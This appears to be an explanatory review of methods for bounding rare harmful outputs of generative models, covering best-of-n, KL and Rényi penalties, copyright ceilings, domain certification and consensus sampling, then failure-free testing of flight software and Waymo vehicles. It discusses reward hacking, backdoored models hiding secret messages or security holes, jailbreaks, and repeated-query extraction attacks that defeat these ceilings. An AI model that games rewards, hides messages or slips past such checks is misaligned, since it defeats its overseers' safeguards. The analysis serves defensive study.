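*Best-of-n* sampling draws n drafts and releases the one with the highest reward. The released draft can be harmful only if at least one of the n drafts is, so if each draft is harmful with probability p, the released draft is harmful with probability at most np. The same argument applies to any single output, so no output has a density ratio above n. The bound holds for any reward model, even one an attacker designed to prefer harmful drafts.

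If no two outputs have the same reward, an output that beats a fraction u of the reference's outputs has a density ratio of n × u^(n−1). With n = 100, the ratio is 100 for the very best outputs, 37 at the 99th percentile and 0.6 at the 95th. *Efficient Best-of-N policy evaluation for inference-time alignment* (2026) notes that samples from the reference model alone are enough to estimate the ratio, although the simplest estimate is generally biased.

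Best-of-100 and a quantilizer with q = 0.01 can each make an output at most 100 times as likely as it is under the base model. On average, the quantilizer's output is at the 99.5th percentile of reward and best-of-100's is at the 99.0th. Best-of-100 is simpler, but it can also return outputs outside the top 1%.

Wahi (2026) points out in *Optimizing the Score, Losing Sight of the Task* that best-of-n can return only what the base model produces, so its chance of returning a rare exploit depends on the exploit's probability and the number of draws. Suppose the reward model scores an exploit above all other outputs and the base model produces it once in 10,000 outputs. Best-of-16 returns it 0.16% of the time, while best-of-10,000 returns it 63% of the time.

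The choice of n affects quality as well as risk. Sriraman and Block (2026), in *Revisiting the (Sub)Optimality of Best-of-N for Inference-Time Alignment*, measure quality by how often an output beats one from the reference model. They prove that best-of-n with a well-chosen n is optimal by this measure if the reward model mostly ranks pairs of typical outputs correctly. If n is too large, best-of-n starts to pick poor outputs that the reward model scores highly, which is known as *reward hacking*. They also propose a variant and prove that its performance does not decline as n grows.

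### What a limit on average divergence allows

Best-of-n requires n generations for every answer. A model trained to produce high-reward outputs needs only one, but the training generally gives no useful limit on the density ratio. Sriraman and Block remark that a uniform limit is unlikely to hold for a good model when outputs are long. The ratios of individual tokens multiply, so if training makes each of 500 tokens 5% more likely, the ratio for the whole output is about 40 billion.

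Unless they build a generator to respect a ratio limit, developers usually penalise an average. The *Kullback–Leibler (KL) divergence* of P from Q is

K = Σ P(y) ln( P(y) / Q(y) ),

the average logarithm of the density ratio over the new generator's outputs, in units called nats. Training then maximises the average reward minus β × K, where β sets the strength of the penalty. According to *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (2025), most implementations of this kind of training use a KL penalty as of 2026. The penalty does help. *Learning a Pessimistic Reward Model in RLHF* (2025) compares training on an ordinary reward model with and without it, and the model trained with the penalty performed much better. With a reward model designed to avoid overrating unfamiliar outputs, however, training worked better without the penalty.

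To see what a KL limit implies for a rare event E, let p be its probability under the reference and a its probability under the new generator. Merging all outputs into two groups, those in E and those outside it, cannot increase the divergence, so

a ln(a/p) + (1 − a) ln( (1 − a)/(1 − p) ) ≤ K.

The term −(1 − a) ln(1 − p) is never negative. Dropping it leaves

a ln(1/p) + a ln a + (1 − a) ln(1 − a) ≤ K.

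The last two terms on the left add up to at least −ln 2, their value at a = 1/2. Therefore

P(E) ≤ (K + ln 2) / ln(1/p).

With K = 10 nats and p = 10^-9, the bound is 0.52. A generator can nearly reach it by sampling from the reference's outputs in E with probability 0.516 and from the reference's other outputs otherwise. Each harmful output is then about 516 million times as likely as under the reference, but the natural logarithm of that ratio is only about 20. For the other outputs the logarithm is about −0.7, so the average over the generator's outputs is about 10 nats.

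*Theoretical guarantees on the best-of-n alignment policy* (2024) examines a standard formula for the KL divergence of best-of-n from its reference, ln n − (n − 1)/n. The true divergence is close to the formula's value when n is small compared with the number of likely outputs, and can be far below it when n is large. The formula gives 10 nats at n ≈ 60,000, where best-of-n can raise the probability of an event from 10^-9 to at most 6 × 10^-5.

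| KL divergence (nats) | Highest probability allowed by the KL limit | Best-of-n with about the same divergence | Highest probability allowed by best-of-n |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 5.9% | n = 6 | 6 × 10^-9 |
| 5 | 27% | n = 402 | 4 × 10^-7 |
| 10 | 52% | n ≈ 60,000 | 6 × 10^-5 |

The table assumes a reference probability of 10^-9. The values in the second column are exact solutions of the two-group inequality, because the simpler formula is loose when K is small and would give 8.2% in the first row.

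A KL limit strict enough to control rare harm allows training to change the model very little. To keep the same event below 10^-6, the limit would have to be about 6 × 10^-6 nats. Divergence also adds up across the tokens of an output, so an average of 0.05 nats per token comes to 10 nats over 200 tokens.

A KL limit guarantees that an event with probability 0 under the reference also has probability 0 under the new generator, as *RL, but don't do anything I wouldn't do* points out. A limit on the total variation distance, the largest difference between the two generators' probabilities for any event, doesn't guarantee this. With a limit of 0.01, the new generator could produce an output 1% of the time even if the reference never produces it.

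### Heavy-tailed reward errors

The KL bound describes the worst generator within the limit, but training may not find it. Whether training moves towards that generator depends on how much reward the rare outputs earn. In *Catastrophic Goodhart*, Kwa, Thomas and Garriga-Alonso (2024) treat the reward as the sum of an output's true utility and an error, and ask how likely very large errors are. In a *heavy-tailed* distribution, the probability of exceeding x falls more slowly than any exponential function of x.

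They prove that if the reward is heavy-tailed under the reference, a generator can have an average reward as high as one likes while its KL divergence from the reference is as close to 0 as one likes. To build such a generator, they raise the probability of a reward above a high threshold t to c/t, which adds at least about c to the average reward. Suppose the reward exceeds t with probability t^-3 under the reference, and take c = 10. With t = 1,000, the new generator exceeds the threshold 1% of the time, and its KL divergence is about 0.15 nats. With t = one million, it exceeds the threshold once in 100,000 outputs, and the divergence is about 0.0003 nats. The average reward rises by at least about 10 in both cases. If the reference's tail were exponential, e^-t, the divergence would stay near 10 nats for both thresholds.

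When the high rewards come from errors, such a generator may be no more useful than the reference. Kwa and colleagues call this catastrophic Goodhart, after Goodhart's law that a measure stops being good once it becomes a target. If the outputs with the largest errors are also harmful, the generator produces rare harms far more often than the reference does, while its average divergence from the reference barely increases.

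They also model optimisation as sampling from the reference and keeping only outputs whose reward exceeds a threshold, as a quantilizer does. If the reward's error is independent of true utility and has a sufficiently heavier tail, expected utility falls back to the reference's as the threshold rises. As q shrinks, a quantilizer can therefore lose its advantage in utility over the reference while the limit on its expected harm, 1/q times the reference's, keeps growing.

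When errors are light-tailed and independent of an unbounded true utility, weakening the penalty raises expected utility without limit. Kwa and colleagues examined two reward models to see which case applies. Rewards for 16,000 texts written by Llama 7B-chat looked approximately normal, and so light-tailed. Rewards for 30,000 random token sequences looked normal for one model and were ambiguous for the other. They also searched for sequences with unusually high rewards. Using the best one for 1% of outputs would raise the average reward by less than 0.03, which is very little for the roughly 13 nats of divergence it would add. They concede that a stronger search might find worse cases, and that independence seems not to hold in practice.

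Light tails don't make a KL limit safe for rare events, though. If rewards under the reference follow a normal distribution, the generator with the highest average reward under a KL limit of 10 nats shifts the reward distribution up by about 4.5 standard deviations. Outputs in the top billionth of the reference by reward then appear about 6% of the time. Best-of-60,000 has the same divergence and raises the average by about 4.3 standard deviations, but those outputs appear at most 0.006% of the time.

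Bounding the reward limits the density ratio. The generator that maximises reward minus β × K has probabilities proportional to Q(y) × exp(reward/β), so if rewards lie between 0 and 1, no density ratio exceeds exp(1/β). For β = 0.1, that is about 22,000. This bound applies to the exact maximiser, which training may not reach. Kwa and colleagues add that clipping a reward can introduce errors. For example, a stock-trading agent with clipped rewards has no incentive to take account of enormous losses.

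### Penalising large ratios more heavily

Zhang, Li and colleagues (2026), in *Tail-Aware Information-Theoretic Bounds for LLM Alignment under Heavy-Tailed Rewards*, replace the KL penalty with the *Rényi divergence*, which for an order α > 1 is

D = ln( Σ Q(y) (P(y)/Q(y))^α ) / (α − 1).

The Rényi divergence D of order α becomes the KL divergence as α falls to 1, and approaches the logarithm of the largest density ratio as α grows. By Hölder's inequality, a limit on D also limits the probability of any event E that has probability p under the reference model: P(E) ≤ (p × e^D)^((α−1)/α). With p = 10^-9 and D = 10 nats, the event's probability is at most 0.47% at order 2 and about 6 × 10^-5 at order 10, compared with 52% under a KL limit of the same size.

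Zhang and colleagues prove that a fixed limit on Rényi divergence keeps the average reward finite when the probability that the reward exceeds x falls at least as fast as exp(−x^θ), up to scale, for some θ > 0. Many heavy-tailed distributions meet this condition, but power laws such as x^-3 do not. For power laws, Hölder's inequality still bounds the average under a limit of order 2 if the reward's variance is finite. Under a limit of order α, the generator with the highest average reward drops every output with a reward below some level t and weights the others in proportion to Q(y) × (reward − t)^(1/(α−1)). As α grows, the exponent approaches 0 and the generator approaches a quantilizer.

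They tested the penalty by training a 1.5-billion-parameter language model on the scores of a small reward model and checking its outputs with a stronger reward model. Ordinary reward scores looked light-tailed, so they raised the scores to the 6th, 8th or 10th power to create heavy tails. With a KL penalty, the stronger model's scores rose at first and then collapsed. With Rényi penalties of orders 2 to 10, those scores generally rose and levelled off. A second experiment, in which a model learned to produce token sequences that exploit a reward model, showed a similar difference between the KL penalty and Rényi penalties of orders 2 and 4.

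These results support the theory but give little evidence about rare harm. Both experiments used another reward model as the final judge, and Zhang and colleagues did not measure how often any rare harmful output occurred. They also used β = 1 throughout. Because Rényi divergence never decreases with its order, the higher-order penalties were at least as large as the KL penalty for any given model, so some of the extra stability may simply come from a larger penalty.

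A Rényi limit is also hard for an auditor to check. For best-of-n, the auditor only has to confirm how many drafts the program compares, but for a trained model, the auditor has to estimate the divergence from samples. Suppose a trained model matches its reference except that it gives one output with probability 10^-6 where the reference gives it with probability 10^-15. That output alone raises the order-2 divergence from 0 to about 7 nats, and a sample of 10,000 has only a 1% chance of containing it.

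## Generators with a built-in ceiling on output probabilities

An auditor can rarely measure the largest density ratio of a trained model, but a program can enforce a limit on it. Before releasing an output, the program divides the generator's probability of producing it by a reference model's, and withholds the output if the ratio is too high. This is feasible for language models because a program can calculate the probability of any whole output. Researchers have proposed such ceilings to guard against copied text, off-topic replies and harms that nobody can detect by inspecting the output. The drawback is usually *abstention*, meaning that the program sometimes gives no answer.

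### Near access-freeness

In US copyright law, infringement requires access to a work and substantial similarity to it. Vyas, Kakade and Barak (2023), in *On Provable Copyright Protection for Generative Models*, therefore compare a generator with one that never had access. For each protected work C in the training data, safe_C is a model trained without C. A generator p is *k-near access-free* if, for every prompt x, work C and output y,

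p(y | x) ≤ 2^k × safe_C(y | x).

By the density-ratio lemma, p then produces something similar to C at most 2^k times as often as safe_C does. A model that has never seen a long poem is extremely unlikely to write it, so even a large value of 2^k may be acceptable. The definition also has a version that limits the KL divergence, which controls rare events less tightly.

Training a separate safe model for every work would be impractical. Vyas and colleagues instead split the training data in two, with each work in only one half, and train models q1 and q2 on the halves. For any work, at least one of the two models has never seen it. The combined generator takes the smaller of the two probabilities for each output and rescales the results so that they add up to 1:

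p(y | x) = min( q1(y | x), q2(y | x) ) / Z(x).

Z(x) is the sum, over all outputs, of the smaller of the two models' probabilities. It equals 1 − TV, where TV is the total variation distance between q1 and q2 on that prompt. The generator is therefore at most 1/(1 − TV) times as likely to produce any given output as either model is. If a work may occur in up to m training items, the method must split the training data into m + 1 separate parts and take the smallest of the m + 1 resulting probabilities for each output.

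Suppose q1 has memorised poem A, q2 has memorised poem B, and there are only three possible outputs.

| Output | q1 | q2 | Smaller of the two | Combined generator |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Poem A | 30% | 0.1% | 0.1% | 0.14% |
| Poem B | 0.1% | 20% | 0.1% | 0.14% |
| Original verse | 69.9% | 79.9% | 69.9% | 99.7% |

The smaller probabilities add up to 0.701, so the ceiling is 1/0.701, or about 1.43, times the safe model's probability. Poem A reaches this ceiling. Picking q1 or q2 at random for each request would reproduce one of the poems 25% of the time.

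Computing Z for whole texts or images is hard, so Vyas and colleagues also give a version that uses rejection sampling. It draws an output from a model trained on all the data, accepts it if its probability under that model is at most 2^k times its probability under each of q1 and q2, and otherwise draws again. If a fraction ν of draws is accepted, the probability of generating any given output is at most 2^k/ν times its probability under each of q1 and q2.

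Vyas and colleagues tried this on CIFAR-10, a standard collection of small photographs, after adding enough copies of two images to make up about 2% of the training set. A threshold of 500 bits rejected 3.5% of the generated images, and none of 2,000 accepted ones reproduced either image. They estimate that a safe model would produce any particular image with a probability of about 2^-7,680, so even a factor of 2^500 leaves the ceiling on an exact copy below 2^-7,000. This estimate does not cover close imitations.

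The method suits copying better than other harms because a particular long passage is usually far less probable than a broad kind of harmful reply. In a test with 350-million-parameter language models, the ceiling averaged 0.228 bits per token. At that average, a 200-token reply would have a ceiling of about 46 bits, or a density ratio of 5 × 10^13. With the reported average of 3.2 bits of randomness per token, one particular passage of that length would still have a probability of only about 10^-180. But if a safe model produces some kind of harmful reply once in a billion outputs, multiplying by 5 × 10^13 gives a bound far above 1.

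### Objections to near access-freeness

The factor 1/(1 − TV) depends on the prompt and can become very large. Suppose a prompt describes the ideas of poem A so precisely that q1 outputs the poem every time, while q2 still outputs it 0.1% of the time. The smaller of the two probabilities is 0.1% for poem A and 0 for everything else, so rescaling raises poem A to 100%. The theorem still holds because the ceiling is now 1,000 times the safe model's probability.

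*Blameless Users in a Clean Room* (Cohen, 2025) proves that a training method with this defect exists, and credits the observation to Thomas Steinke. Copyright protects a work's wording but not its ideas, so a user who types in only the ideas has done nothing wrong, yet still receives a verbatim copy.

A program could prevent this by sometimes abstaining. It would draw one draft from q1, release it with probability min(1, q2/q1), and otherwise give no answer. The probability of each output would then be the smaller of its probabilities under q1 and q2. On the prompt about poem A's ideas, the program would recite the poem 0.1% of the time and abstain 99.9% of the time. With the probabilities in the table, it would abstain 29.9% of the time.

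Even a fixed ceiling for all prompts does not protect against repeated queries. Cohen constructs a model that answers prompt number i with the i-th block of k bits of its training data. A model that outputs random bits produces any given block with probability 2^-k, so the density ratio between the two models never exceeds 2^k. Yet a user can recover all the training data by asking for each block in turn. With k = 10, recovering a novel of half a million characters, stored at 8 bits each, takes 400,000 queries.

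That model is artificial, but Cohen also reviews an attack on image generators by Li, Shen and Kawaguchi (2024). Querying repeatedly with a picture's original caption and keeping the closest result raised the rate of copying from 0.40% to 13.64%. With optimised prompts, repeated querying raised it from 8.52% to 77.36%. Cohen finds the single-query rates more telling because a short caption contains nothing that copyright protects. However, the theorem does not apply as stated to the attacked program, which fixed the share of drafts it accepted rather than the threshold k. *What Does a Copyright Budget Certify?* (2026) cites newer work that extracted training text from language models protected in this way and found that the guarantees can be numerically uninformative in realistic fine-tuning, because memorisation makes the probabilities of a few tokens spike sharply.

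Lawyers have objected to the definition. Lee, Cooper and Grimmelmann, whom Cohen quotes, point out that a defendant who copied a work cannot escape liability by showing that they would otherwise have copied it from somewhere else. Cohen agrees, and says that any protection the method offers comes from making similar outputs rare. Elkin-Koren and colleagues consider such criteria too strict about public-domain works and fair use, and too lenient when many training items contain the same protected passage.

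Vyas and colleagues anticipated the objection that a prompt can contain the protected text and ask for a copy. The safe model will comply with such a prompt too, so the ceiling permits the copy. They compare this to pasting text into a word processor, which nobody would blame on the software. They also state that their method cannot rule out infringement in all settings. Cohen concedes that the method may be useful in many natural settings.

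Cohen's alternative covers a user's whole interaction with a model, however many prompts it takes, and compares it with the same interaction in a "clean room" where the model never had the work. Differential privacy, a way of training that limits the influence of any single training item, provides this protection if no protected expression occurs in more than one item. The bound adds up over all protected works. With 200,000 works and a privacy parameter of 5, limiting the risk of copying to 10% requires a user whose chance of copying by accident in the clean room is about 3 × 10^-9. (Cohen's own figure of about 10^-6 seems to omit a factor of e^5.)

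*Anchored Decoding* (2026) keeps near access-freeness but uses a different reference, a safe model trained only on permissively licensed text. This removes the need to keep each work out of one half of the data. A single budget covers the whole output, but it still applies to only one prompt at a time.

### Domain certification

A health service may want its chatbot to discuss nothing but health, even when a user adds a string of characters that defeats the model's safety training. Emde, Paren and colleagues (2025), in *Shh, don't say that! Domain Certification in LLMs*, propose a ceiling that holds for every prompt. Their program, VALID, combines a capable language model L with a small guide model G trained only on text from the intended domain. L drafts a reply y of N tokens to the prompt x, and the program releases it if

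L(y | x) ≤ 2^(kN) × G(y).

Otherwise it draws again, and after T failures it abstains. A reply that passes the test has a probability of at most 2^(kN) × G(y) on each draw, and there are at most T draws. The probability that the whole system M gives this reply therefore satisfies

M(y | x) ≤ T × 2^(kN) × G(y).

G's score depends only on the reply, so the right-hand side is the same for every prompt, including attacks nobody has invented yet. The limit on the number of draws also matters, because a program that kept drawing until something passed could release a very unlikely reply with near certainty, as in the example of the recited poem. The allowance grows with N because the density ratios of the individual tokens multiply.

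Emde and colleagues tested the method on medical questions, computing news and Shakespeare. They set k so that the program rejected 10% of genuine in-domain text. In all three domains, 95% of the off-topic samples then had a ceiling below 10^-10. For medical questions, L was Llama-3-8B, and G had 184 million parameters. With one draw per prompt, the program had to reject about 15% of good medical answers to keep the ceiling at or below 10^-5 for every off-topic string in the test set.

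They also measured how much the ceiling lowers scores on PubMedQA, a benchmark of questions about medical research. A question counted as correct only if L chose the right answer and the program accepted the benchmark's full-length answer. The score was 73.4% without a ceiling, 66.7% with a ceiling of 10^-5 and 47.7% with a ceiling of 10^-10.

Each of these ceilings applies to a single string. Emde and colleagues describe a service that handles ten requests a second and can tolerate one reply a year from a set of off-topic test strings, and they recommend a ceiling of about 10^-9. If the set contains 1,000 strings, the strings' ceilings can add up to 10^-6, which would allow about 300 such replies a year. Bounding the total probability of off-topic replies means adding up the ceilings of all possible off-topic strings. Emde and colleagues call this sum intractable and instead use the largest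 ceiling in a finite sample.

A system can fail every time even if the ceiling on every string is tiny. Suppose k is 5 bits and an attack makes L write off-topic replies of 50 tokens, with 32 equally likely options for each token, while G gives each of those options a probability of 1/1,000. L's probability for each token is then about 31 times G's, just under the permitted 32, so every reply passes. The ceiling on any single reply is about 2 × 10^-75, but the system always goes off topic. Ordinary text has fewer options per token, but most kinds of harm can be worded in a huge number of ways.

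Because the guide doesn't use the prompt, the program may also release a reply that suits a different question. For example, "Once a year" is a sensible reply from a tax chatbot to someone who asks how often to file a return, but the program may give the same reply to someone who asks how often to shower. A small guide may also fail to distinguish a sentence from its opposite, so dangerous medical advice in ordinary medical language can pass. Emde and colleagues accept that VALID probably cannot align a model with its developers' values, although it can keep the model from discussing other subjects.

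### Consensus sampling

VALID depends on one trusted guide. *Consensus Sampling for Safer Generative AI* (Kalai, Kalai and Zamir, 2025) instead assumes that some models in a group are safe, without requiring anyone to know which. It addresses harms that can't be detected by inspecting the output, such as a secret message hidden in an ordinary-looking image or a subtle security hole in a long program. A model that hides a particular message makes the resulting image far more likely than a safe model would, so comparing the probabilities that different models assign to the image can reveal the problem.

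Given m models, of which the user believes at least s to be safe, the algorithm repeats these steps for up to R rounds and abstains if it has released nothing by then:

1. Pick one of the m models at random and draw an output y from it.
2. Compute the probability that each of the m models gives to y.
3. Release y with probability equal to the average of the s smallest of these probabilities divided by the average of all m.

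The chance of drawing y in a round is the average of all m probabilities, so the chance of drawing and releasing it is the average of the s smallest. That is never more than the average over any s of the models, including the s safest. Adding up over all harmful outputs and R rounds gives

P(harmful output) ≤ R × (average query risk of the s safest models).

In the following example, the user assumes that two of three models are safe, and the third always produces the harmful output.

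| Output | Model 1 | Model 2 | Model 3 | Average of the two smallest |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Answer A | 60% | 40% | 0% | 20% |
| Answer B | 39.9% | 59.9% | 0% | 19.95% |
| Harmful output | 0.1% | 0.1% | 100% | 0.1% |

A single round releases an output 40% of the time. Over five rounds, the algorithm abstains 7.7% of the time and releases the harmful output 0.23% of the time, within the limit of 0.5% (5 × 0.1%). A model picked at random would produce the harmful output 33% of the time.

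If Z is the chance that one round releases an output, the algorithm abstains over R rounds with probability (1 − Z)^R. Z depends on the overlap between the safe models, which is the sum over all outputs of the smallest probability that any safe model gives each one. With two safe models out of three and an overlap of 0.2, the chance of abstaining is at most 0.9^R. Guaranteeing an abstention rate below 5% takes 29 rounds, which raises the limit on harm to 29 times the safe models' average risk. Kalai and colleagues prove that no other method can improve on both the algorithm's abstention rate and its worst-case density ratio.

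For long texts, the overlap can be far smaller. Suppose two safe models differ only in 20 independent choices of style, and for each choice one model picks the first option 90% of the time and the other picks the second option 90% of the time. Their overlap is about 8 in a million. If the third model assigns zero probability to all of these texts, the algorithm needs about 176,000 rounds to answer half of the requests, and the limit on harm grows by the same factor. Kalai and colleagues reply that a good model tends to continue in whatever style a text began, so its choices are not independent. They also suggest short, constrained answers, or having large models give hints to a small common model that writes the final text. They leave raising the overlap mostly to future work.

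Their image experiment avoided the problem by using the same model, Janus-Pro-7B, as two of the three sources. The third source used that model to hide a 20-digit card number in each image. Over 30 prompts, the algorithm never released an image with a hidden number, and its abstention rate fell from 37% with one round to zero with four. Because identical safe models overlap completely, the theory predicts abstention rates of 50% with one round and 6% with four, but the sample is too small to distinguish these from the observed rates. It is also small enough that the 95% interval for the rate of unsafe images extends to 12%.

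If Model 2 in the table also always produced the harmful output, the assumption of two safe models would be false. Within five rounds, the algorithm would release the harmful output 97% of the time. Setting s = 1 would lower this to 0.5%, because Model 1 would block nearly every draft. The algorithm would then abstain on 99.5% of requests, and everything it released would be harmful. With s = 1, a single faulty model can also make the algorithm abstain.

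The guarantee also weakens when the supposedly safe models share a flaw, since their average risk is then high. Kalai and colleagues therefore expect their method to work better against backdoors than against jailbreaks. An attacker would have to plant a backdoor in more than m − s of the models, while a jailbreak often works on many models at once. *LLMs as a Jury* (2026) shows how common shared errors can be, even among four models from different families. When all four gave the same answer, it was right 99.5% of the time on MATH-500 (mathematics problems), but only 76.9% on GPQA (difficult science questions) and 70.2% on MMLU-Pro (questions on many subjects). The test measured agreement on final answers and did not use consensus sampling, but a shared mistake would make a bad output more likely in either case.

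As with near access-freeness, the limits on leakage add up over repeated use. Kalai and colleagues prove that one output can leak at most log2(R + 1) bits of a secret beyond what the safe models would reveal. With four rounds (R = 4), that is 2.3 bits per image, so the combined limit for 29 images would allow the whole card number to leak.

### What an auditor has to check

An auditor can verify the ratio test by reading its few lines of code. The auditor also has to check that the probabilities in the test describe the distribution that the program actually samples from. Suppose a program samples at temperature 0.5 but tests with probabilities at temperature 1. If a token has a probability of 60% at temperature 1 and the only alternative has 40%, the program actually samples the first token with a probability of 69%. Over 200 such tokens, the reply is about 3 × 10^12 times as likely as the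 test's probabilities imply. The auditor also has to find out what happens after an abstention, because if the surrounding software submits the request again, each attempt adds to T or R. For a version of near access-freeness that redraws until something passes, the auditor needs the share of drafts accepted on each prompt, because the ceiling is inversely proportional to it.

An auditor cannot tell from the code how the reference models were trained. For near access-freeness, the auditor has to establish that no work appears in both halves of the data, even as a close copy or long quotation. If poem A were in both halves and each model output it 30% of the time, the combined generator could output it 37% of the time. For domain certification, the auditor has to check that G's training data contained nothing off-topic. In the medical test, Emde and colleagues also trained G on answers generated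 by L, so the auditor would have to check those too. In consensus sampling, models are more likely to fail together if they share a base model or training data, or if they were trained on one another's outputs.

Finally, the auditor has to establish the reference models' own risk, because the ceiling is only a multiple of that risk. For copied text, the argument for a low risk relies on the length of the work, since nobody could measure a probability of 10^-180 by sampling. In domain certification, the auditor can calculate G(y) exactly for any given string but has no practical way to sum it over all harmful strings. For consensus sampling with 29 rounds, limiting the query risk to 10^-8 requires an average risk of at most 3.4 × 10^-10 among the safe models. Showing this by counting would take nearly nine billion harmless outputs from each safe model and a judge that can recognise the harm.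 No such judge exists for hidden messages and undetectable security holes, so the auditor has to rely on how the developers built and trained the models.

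## Flight software and driverless cars tested without a failure

Aircraft makers and driverless-car companies had to argue that their systems had very low failure rates long before anyone audited a language model. Their simplest evidence is a long test in which nothing fails. This gives an upper confidence limit on the failure rate, but halving the limit takes twice as much testing, and some safety targets would take hundreds of thousands of years to confirm this way.

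### The limit from a clean test

The limit of about 0.03% from 10,000 clean outputs, worked out earlier, is one case of a general formula. If n independent trials each fail with the same unknown probability q, the 95% limit is the q that solves (1 − q)^n = 0.05:

q = 1 − 0.05^(1/n).

If the true q is above this limit, a test with no failures had less than a 5% chance of occurring, so the limit falls below the true value at most 5% of the time. Since ln 0.05 is about −3.0 and ln(1 − q) is close to −q when q is small, the limit is roughly 3/n. For 100 trials, the exact limit is 2.95% and the approximation gives 3%.

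The *Clopper–Pearson interval* extends the same reasoning to any number of failures. If k of n trials fail, the upper limit is the q at which k or fewer failures have a 5% chance:

Σ C(n, i) q^i (1 − q)^(n−i) = 0.05, summing from i = 0 to k,

where C(n, i) is the number of ways to choose i trials out of n. The lower limit is the q at which k or more failures have a 5% chance. A two-sided 95% interval uses 2.5% at each end, which raises the upper limit for a clean test from 3/n to about 3.7/n. For 2 failures in 10,000 trials, the one-sided upper limit is 0.063% and the two-sided interval runs from 0.0024% to 0.072%.

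| 95% upper limit wanted | Trials needed with no failures | With one failure | With three failures |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10^-3 | 2,995 | about 4,740 | about 7,750 |
| 10^-6 | 3.0 million | 4.7 million | 7.8 million |
| 10^-9 | 3.0 billion | 4.7 billion | 7.8 billion |

A system can easily fail a test that allows no failures even if its true failure probability is below the limit. With the number of trials in the second column, a system at half the limit has a 22% chance of passing, and one at a tenth of the limit has a 74% chance.

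### A billionth per hour

US rules for civil airliners set a target of fewer than 10^-9 catastrophic failure conditions per hour of operation. Littlewood and Strigini (1993), in *Validation of Ultra-High Dependability for Software-based Systems*, note that this figure excludes software faults, but argue that software should not be exempt when engineers quantify every other risk. They also consider the target reasonable, because at that rate a fleet of 1,000 aircraft has about a 10% chance of at least one such failure in 30 years, and each aircraft has many critical systems.

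Showing with 95% confidence that a failure rate is at most 10^-9 per hour takes three billion hours of testing without a failure, or about 342,000 years. Butler and Finelli, in *The Infeasibility of Quantifying the Reliability of Life-Critical Real-Time Software*, a NASA paper from the same year, use a target ten times stricter, a failure probability of 10^-9 for a ten-hour flight. A single copy of a system that just meets this target would run for an average of 10^10 hours, or 1.14 million years, before failing. With 10,000 copies running at once, testers would wait an average of 114 years for the first failure. Butler and Finelli add that fault-tolerant systems cost so much that testers can rarely run more than ten copies.

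Faster testing helps only some systems. A flight controller handles at least ten inputs a second, or 360,000 in ten hours, so each input must have a failure probability of at most 2.8 × 10^-15. Butler and Finelli calculate that a system that receives one input a day would need 1.3 years of testing if testers could check each input in a tenth of a second. They doubt that real-time systems can benefit, because slower systems usually need more time for each input and somebody has to work out whether each answer is right.

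Another approach is to have three teams write the same program separately and use the majority output. If each version fails once in a million runs and the failures are independent, two or more fail together with probability 3 × 10^-12. At one run a second, that is about 10^-8 per hour. Without independence, the hourly probability could be anywhere from 0 to about 10^-2. In an experiment by Knight and Leveson, which Butler and Finelli describe, 27 versions of one program processed a million inputs and failed together far more often than independence predicts. One reason, according to Littlewood and Strigini, is that some inputs are harder than others, so an input that makes one version fail is more likely to make another fail.

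Testers can't establish independence at the required level either. Suppose each version fails at a rate of 10^-5 per hour and two versions fail together at a rate of 10^-7 per hour. A century of testing has a 92% chance of showing no joint failure. Testers who assumed independence would estimate the joint failure rate at 3 × 10^-10 per hour, more than 300 times too low.

Certification therefore relies on other evidence. The guidance for airliner software that Littlewood and Strigini quote calls for good development practice and documentation. It sets no numerical requirement for software errors, because no available method gives numbers that certifiers can trust. *Software Reliability and the Misuse of Statistics* cites a software standard that similarly sets no numerical requirement. It also notes that IEC 61508, an international standard for safety-related electronics, recommends statistical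 testing but acknowledges that it is hard to show ultra-high reliability that way.

Engineers can also keep designs simple, change proven designs in small steps and separate the safety-critical functions from the rest. Mathematical proof can rule out some faults, and Johnson and Butler argue in *Design for Validation* that it is practical only if engineers design the system with proof in mind. But proofs can contain mistakes, and they apply to a formal description of the system, which may not match the system in use.

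British nuclear guidelines instead reduced what the software had to achieve. They did not let anyone assume a failure probability lower than 10^-4 per demand for safety-critical software, so plants also needed separate safety mechanisms. Littlewood and Strigini consider the qualitative methods worthwhile but far short of demonstrating 10^-9. They think a team that met that target would not know it until the product had been in use for a very long time.

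### 275 million miles

Driverless cars have a more modest target, because human drivers set the benchmark. In 2013, US traffic killed 1.09 people per 100 million miles. Kalra and Paddock, in *Driving to Safety*, a 2016 report from the RAND Corporation, treat each mile as an independent trial that succeeds with probability R = 1 − 1.09 × 10^-8. The number of failure-free miles needed for confidence C is

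n = ln(1 − C) / ln(R),

which for 95% confidence is 275 million. A hundred cars driving day and night at 25 miles an hour would take 12.5 years.

That is the most favourable case, since it requires a fleet with no deaths. If the fleet's true death rate were 20% below the human rate, a test would need about five billion miles to have a 50% chance of showing the difference with 95% confidence, and eleven billion to have an 80% chance. For a fleet with half the human rate, an exact calculation gives about 1.8 billion miles.

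Waymo, Alphabet's driverless taxi company, had driven 271.3 million miles without a human driver by the end of June 2026. It publishes its crash rates alongside those of human drivers on similar streets. The counts below are calculated from its published differences, and the intervals don't include uncertainty in the human benchmark.

| Crashes over 271.3 million miles | Waymo | Human benchmark | 95% interval for the reduction |
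|---|---|---|---|
| Any reported injury | 183 | 1,024 | 79% to 85% |
| Airbag deployment in any vehicle | 80 | 437 | 77% to 85% |
| Serious injury or death | 3 | 58 | 85% to 99% |

These figures support strong claims about injuries, but they don't yet show that Waymo's death rate is below the national benchmark of 1.09 per 100 million miles. Even with no deaths, the upper limit would be 1.10. *Data: Waymo robotaxis in Phoenix crash less than humans* describes a death in September 2025, when a motorcyclist ran into the back of a Waymo car, fell into the road and was hit by another vehicle. Counting that death, regardless of blame, raises the limit to 1.75. The benchmark also includes motorways and all types of vehicle, so it is a poor match for city taxis. Clubic's *Waymo affirme avoir évité 841 blessures en 271 millions de miles* reports that Waymo doesn't have enough miles to analyse fatal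 crashes separately. Waymo added 50 million miles between March and June, and at that pace it would reach 1.8 billion in nearly eight years.

The peer-reviewed evidence covers fewer miles. Waymo describes a paper accepted by *Traffic Injury Prevention* that covers 56.7 million miles and 11 types of crash. According to eWeek's *Waymo's Safety Stats Are So Good*, the paper found 85% fewer suspected serious injuries. At the current benchmark, human drivers would have about 12 crashes with such injuries over that distance, so Waymo probably had about two. The 95% interval for the reduction would then be roughly 40% to 98%.

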